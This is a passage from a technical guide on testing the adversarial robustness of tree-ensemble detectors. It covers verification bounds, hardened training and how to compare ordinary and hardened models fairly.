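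$$\min_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \leq k} s(x') \;=\; \beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{K} \min\{\,v(\ell) : \ell \text{ in tree } t \text{ and reachable within } k\,\}$$

For an ordinary ensemble, the right-hand side is only the quick lower bound described earlier, but for a large-spread ensemble it is exact. Computing the exact value for a large-spread ensemble therefore takes one pass through the trees instead of a search over leaf tuples.

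The detector in the running example doesn't meet this condition, so its quick bound at ε = 0.3 was too low. Trees A and B split the count at 3.5 and 4.0, so the detector's spread is 0.5. It is large-spread only for budgets below 0.25, which are too small to change a count.

Under L1 or L2, however, the perturbation used to change one tree's output leaves less for the others. Each reachable leaf requires a certain perturbation and gives the attacker a certain gain, and the attacker can choose at most one leaf per tree while keeping the total perturbation within the limit. This is a form of the knapsack problem, and Calzavara and colleagues prove that verification remains NP-hard. They give an algorithm for these distances whose running time depends on the size of both the model and the numbers involved, and report that it is fast in practice. Overall, their verification was up to two orders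 of magnitude faster than existing methods for ordinary ensembles.

The restriction limits what the model can learn. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the budget is 0.1, split values in different trees must be more than 0.2 apart, so at most five trees can use the feature. Calzavara and colleagues consider their models accurate enough for practical use, but testers should check this on their own data.

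A tester can compute the spread directly from the exported trees. If validity rules link several features, the worst leaves may be incompatible, and the formula then gives only a lower bound. A model that is quick to verify isn't necessarily robust, because the formula may show in a fraction of a second that most inputs have evasions.

### Putting bounds on the gain

Zhang and colleagues ran their leaf-tuple attack and the exact integer program on ordinary XGBoost models and on models trained with robust splitting. The table shows the average L∞ distances and the implied gains.

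| Data set | Exact, ordinary | Exact, hardened | Gain, exact | Gain, leaf-tuple attack | Gain, guaranteed by bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 0.014 | 0.278 | 20× | 10× | 8.8× |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.078 | 6.0× | 3.5× | 2.7× |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.065 | 0.317 | 4.9× | 3.4× | 3.2× |
| Forest cover type | 0.028 | 0.044 | 1.6× | 1.5× | none |
| ijcnn1 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 1.2× | 1.15× | none |

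On the ten-digit task, the attack measured only half of the true gain in robustness, because the distances it found were about twice the minimum on the ordinary model but only 7% above it on the hardened one. Chen and colleagues' black-box attack also understated every gain in their table. An attack can instead overstate the gain if hardening makes evasions harder to find without moving them much farther away, as may have happened with the 2016 model under L0.

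The last column avoids this problem. With $\ell$ and $u$ for the lower and upper bounds on a model's average minimum distance, the true gain lies in the range

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{hardened}}}{u_{\text{ordinary}}} \;\leq\; \text{gain} \;\leq\; \frac{u_{\text{hardened}}}{\ell_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

The lower bounds come from the tree-merging method described earlier. For the ten digits, they show a gain by a factor of at least 8.8 (0.255/0.029). Computing them for the hardened model took about 7.5 seconds per input, compared with 13 minutes for the exact program. For forest cover type and ijcnn1, the lower end of the range for the gain is just under 1, so only the exact search shows that hardening helped. The exact averages for the ten digits, Fashion-MNIST and forest cover type again use only 50 inputs each.

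The same reasoning applies at a fixed budget. The tester finds the smallest gain consistent with the results by counting undecided inputs as evadable for the hardened model and robust for the ordinary one.

Hardened models may also take longer to check. Many need deeper trees, and Gerlach and colleagues found in their 2025 study of robust training that solving time for random forests rose steeply with depth. But in Zhang and colleagues' L∞ tests, hardening raised the exact program's time from 29 to 99 seconds on the MNIST 2-against-6 task and lowered it from 6.6 to 3.6 seconds on ijcnn1.

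### Training and testing with the same attack

In their July 2026 study, Rajhans and Khawarev hardened tree ensembles with Square Attack. They attacked training records at the full budget of 0.3 standard deviations, added altered copies equal in number to a quarter of the training set, and retrained the models. On the phishing data, XGBoost's robustness index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while clean accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points.

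Square Attack also generated the training examples, so this test is the most likely to overstate the new model's robustness. Under ZOO, the same model's index fell from 0.977 to 0.928. The altered copies may have given the trees new values to split on, some close enough for ZOO's small steps to cross. This explanation seems more likely than the smoother surface that Rajhans and Khawarev suggest.

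The other models gave mixed results:

- The phishing forest got worse under Square Attack, from 0.769 to 0.720, and slightly worse under ZOO and HopSkipJump.
- The UNSW-NB15 forest improved from 0.184 to 0.340 under Square Attack but hardly changed under the other two attacks.
- XGBoost on UNSW-NB15 improved under all three, by 0.075 under Square Attack, 0.045 under ZOO and 0.081 under HopSkipJump.

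Only the last result suggests a gain that isn't specific to one attack. But ZOO and the short HopSkipJump runs were weak tests, and the study didn't include a white-box or exact search.

None of these attacks enforced feature types, so part of the improvement may come from inputs that can't exist. In the running example, the flagged record with $a = 5$ and $n = 4$ has a false evasion at a count of 3.9999. Suppose retraining moves tree B's split from 4.0 to 3.5. That false evasion disappears, and the nearest evasion found by a search that treats counts as continuous is now at a count of 6.5. The measured distance grows 25,000-fold, to 2.5. Yet the original and retrained detectors give the same score to every valid record, and the nearest valid evasion is still at distance 3.

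Retraining on copies that give fractional values to whole-number features could easily move splits in this way. A tester would have to repeat both measurements with the feature-type rules enforced before concluding that the phishing model has a higher index.

### Making the comparison fair

The ordinary and hardened models must be tested on the same inputs. On the same 500 ijcnn1 test records, the exact average distance is 0.031 for the ordinary model and 0.036 for the hardened one, so the hardened model is slightly more robust. Zhang and colleagues' main results list 0.031 for the ordinary model but 0.022 for the hardened one, which makes the hardened model look weaker, because the second average covers 1,000 records. Changing the sample made a bigger difference to the hardened model's average than hardening did. The paper doesn't explain why, but a test file that isn't in random order could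 have this effect.

Models can also end up being compared on different samples when each is attacked only on the inputs it classifies correctly. If a hardened model misclassifies more inputs, those inputs are left out of its average distance, and they may well be the ones nearest the decision boundary. On COD-RNA, hardening raised the error rate from 3.5% to 12%. Counting misclassified inputs as distance 0 reduces the gain there from 1.6 to about 1.45, assuming that the attacked inputs were typical. Robust accuracy over all inputs needs no such correction because it already counts misclassified inputs as failures.

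Another reason to report clean accuracy with every robustness figure is that model size affects both. On forest cover type, the average black-box distance for Chen and colleagues' hardened model fell from 0.125 with 20 trees to 0.073 with 200, while its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 89.4%. With 80 trees each, the hardened model's distance was 1.33 times the ordinary model's, but its accuracy was three percentage points lower. A hardened model with 140 trees nearly matched the accuracy of the ordinary model with 80, and its distance was 1.26 times as large.

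The validity rules and the stage at which the attack applies them must also be the same. *FraudBench* used Square Attack on a neural network and an XGBoost model for payment fraud. Without validity rules, the neural network ranked fraud better, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.109, compared with 0.037 for XGBoost. After the benchmark discarded invalid records, XGBoost scored higher, at 0.548 compared with 0.432. Neither result shows which model is more robust, because only 3% of the changed records were valid for XGBoost, compared with 22% for the neural network. The filtered result therefore partly measures how often the attack failed to produce a valid record.

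The test should also go beyond what the training prepared the model for, with budgets above the training ε, at least one attack that supplied no training examples, and more than one distance. The hardened model of Kantchelian and colleagues would have looked like a clear success if they had measured only L0.
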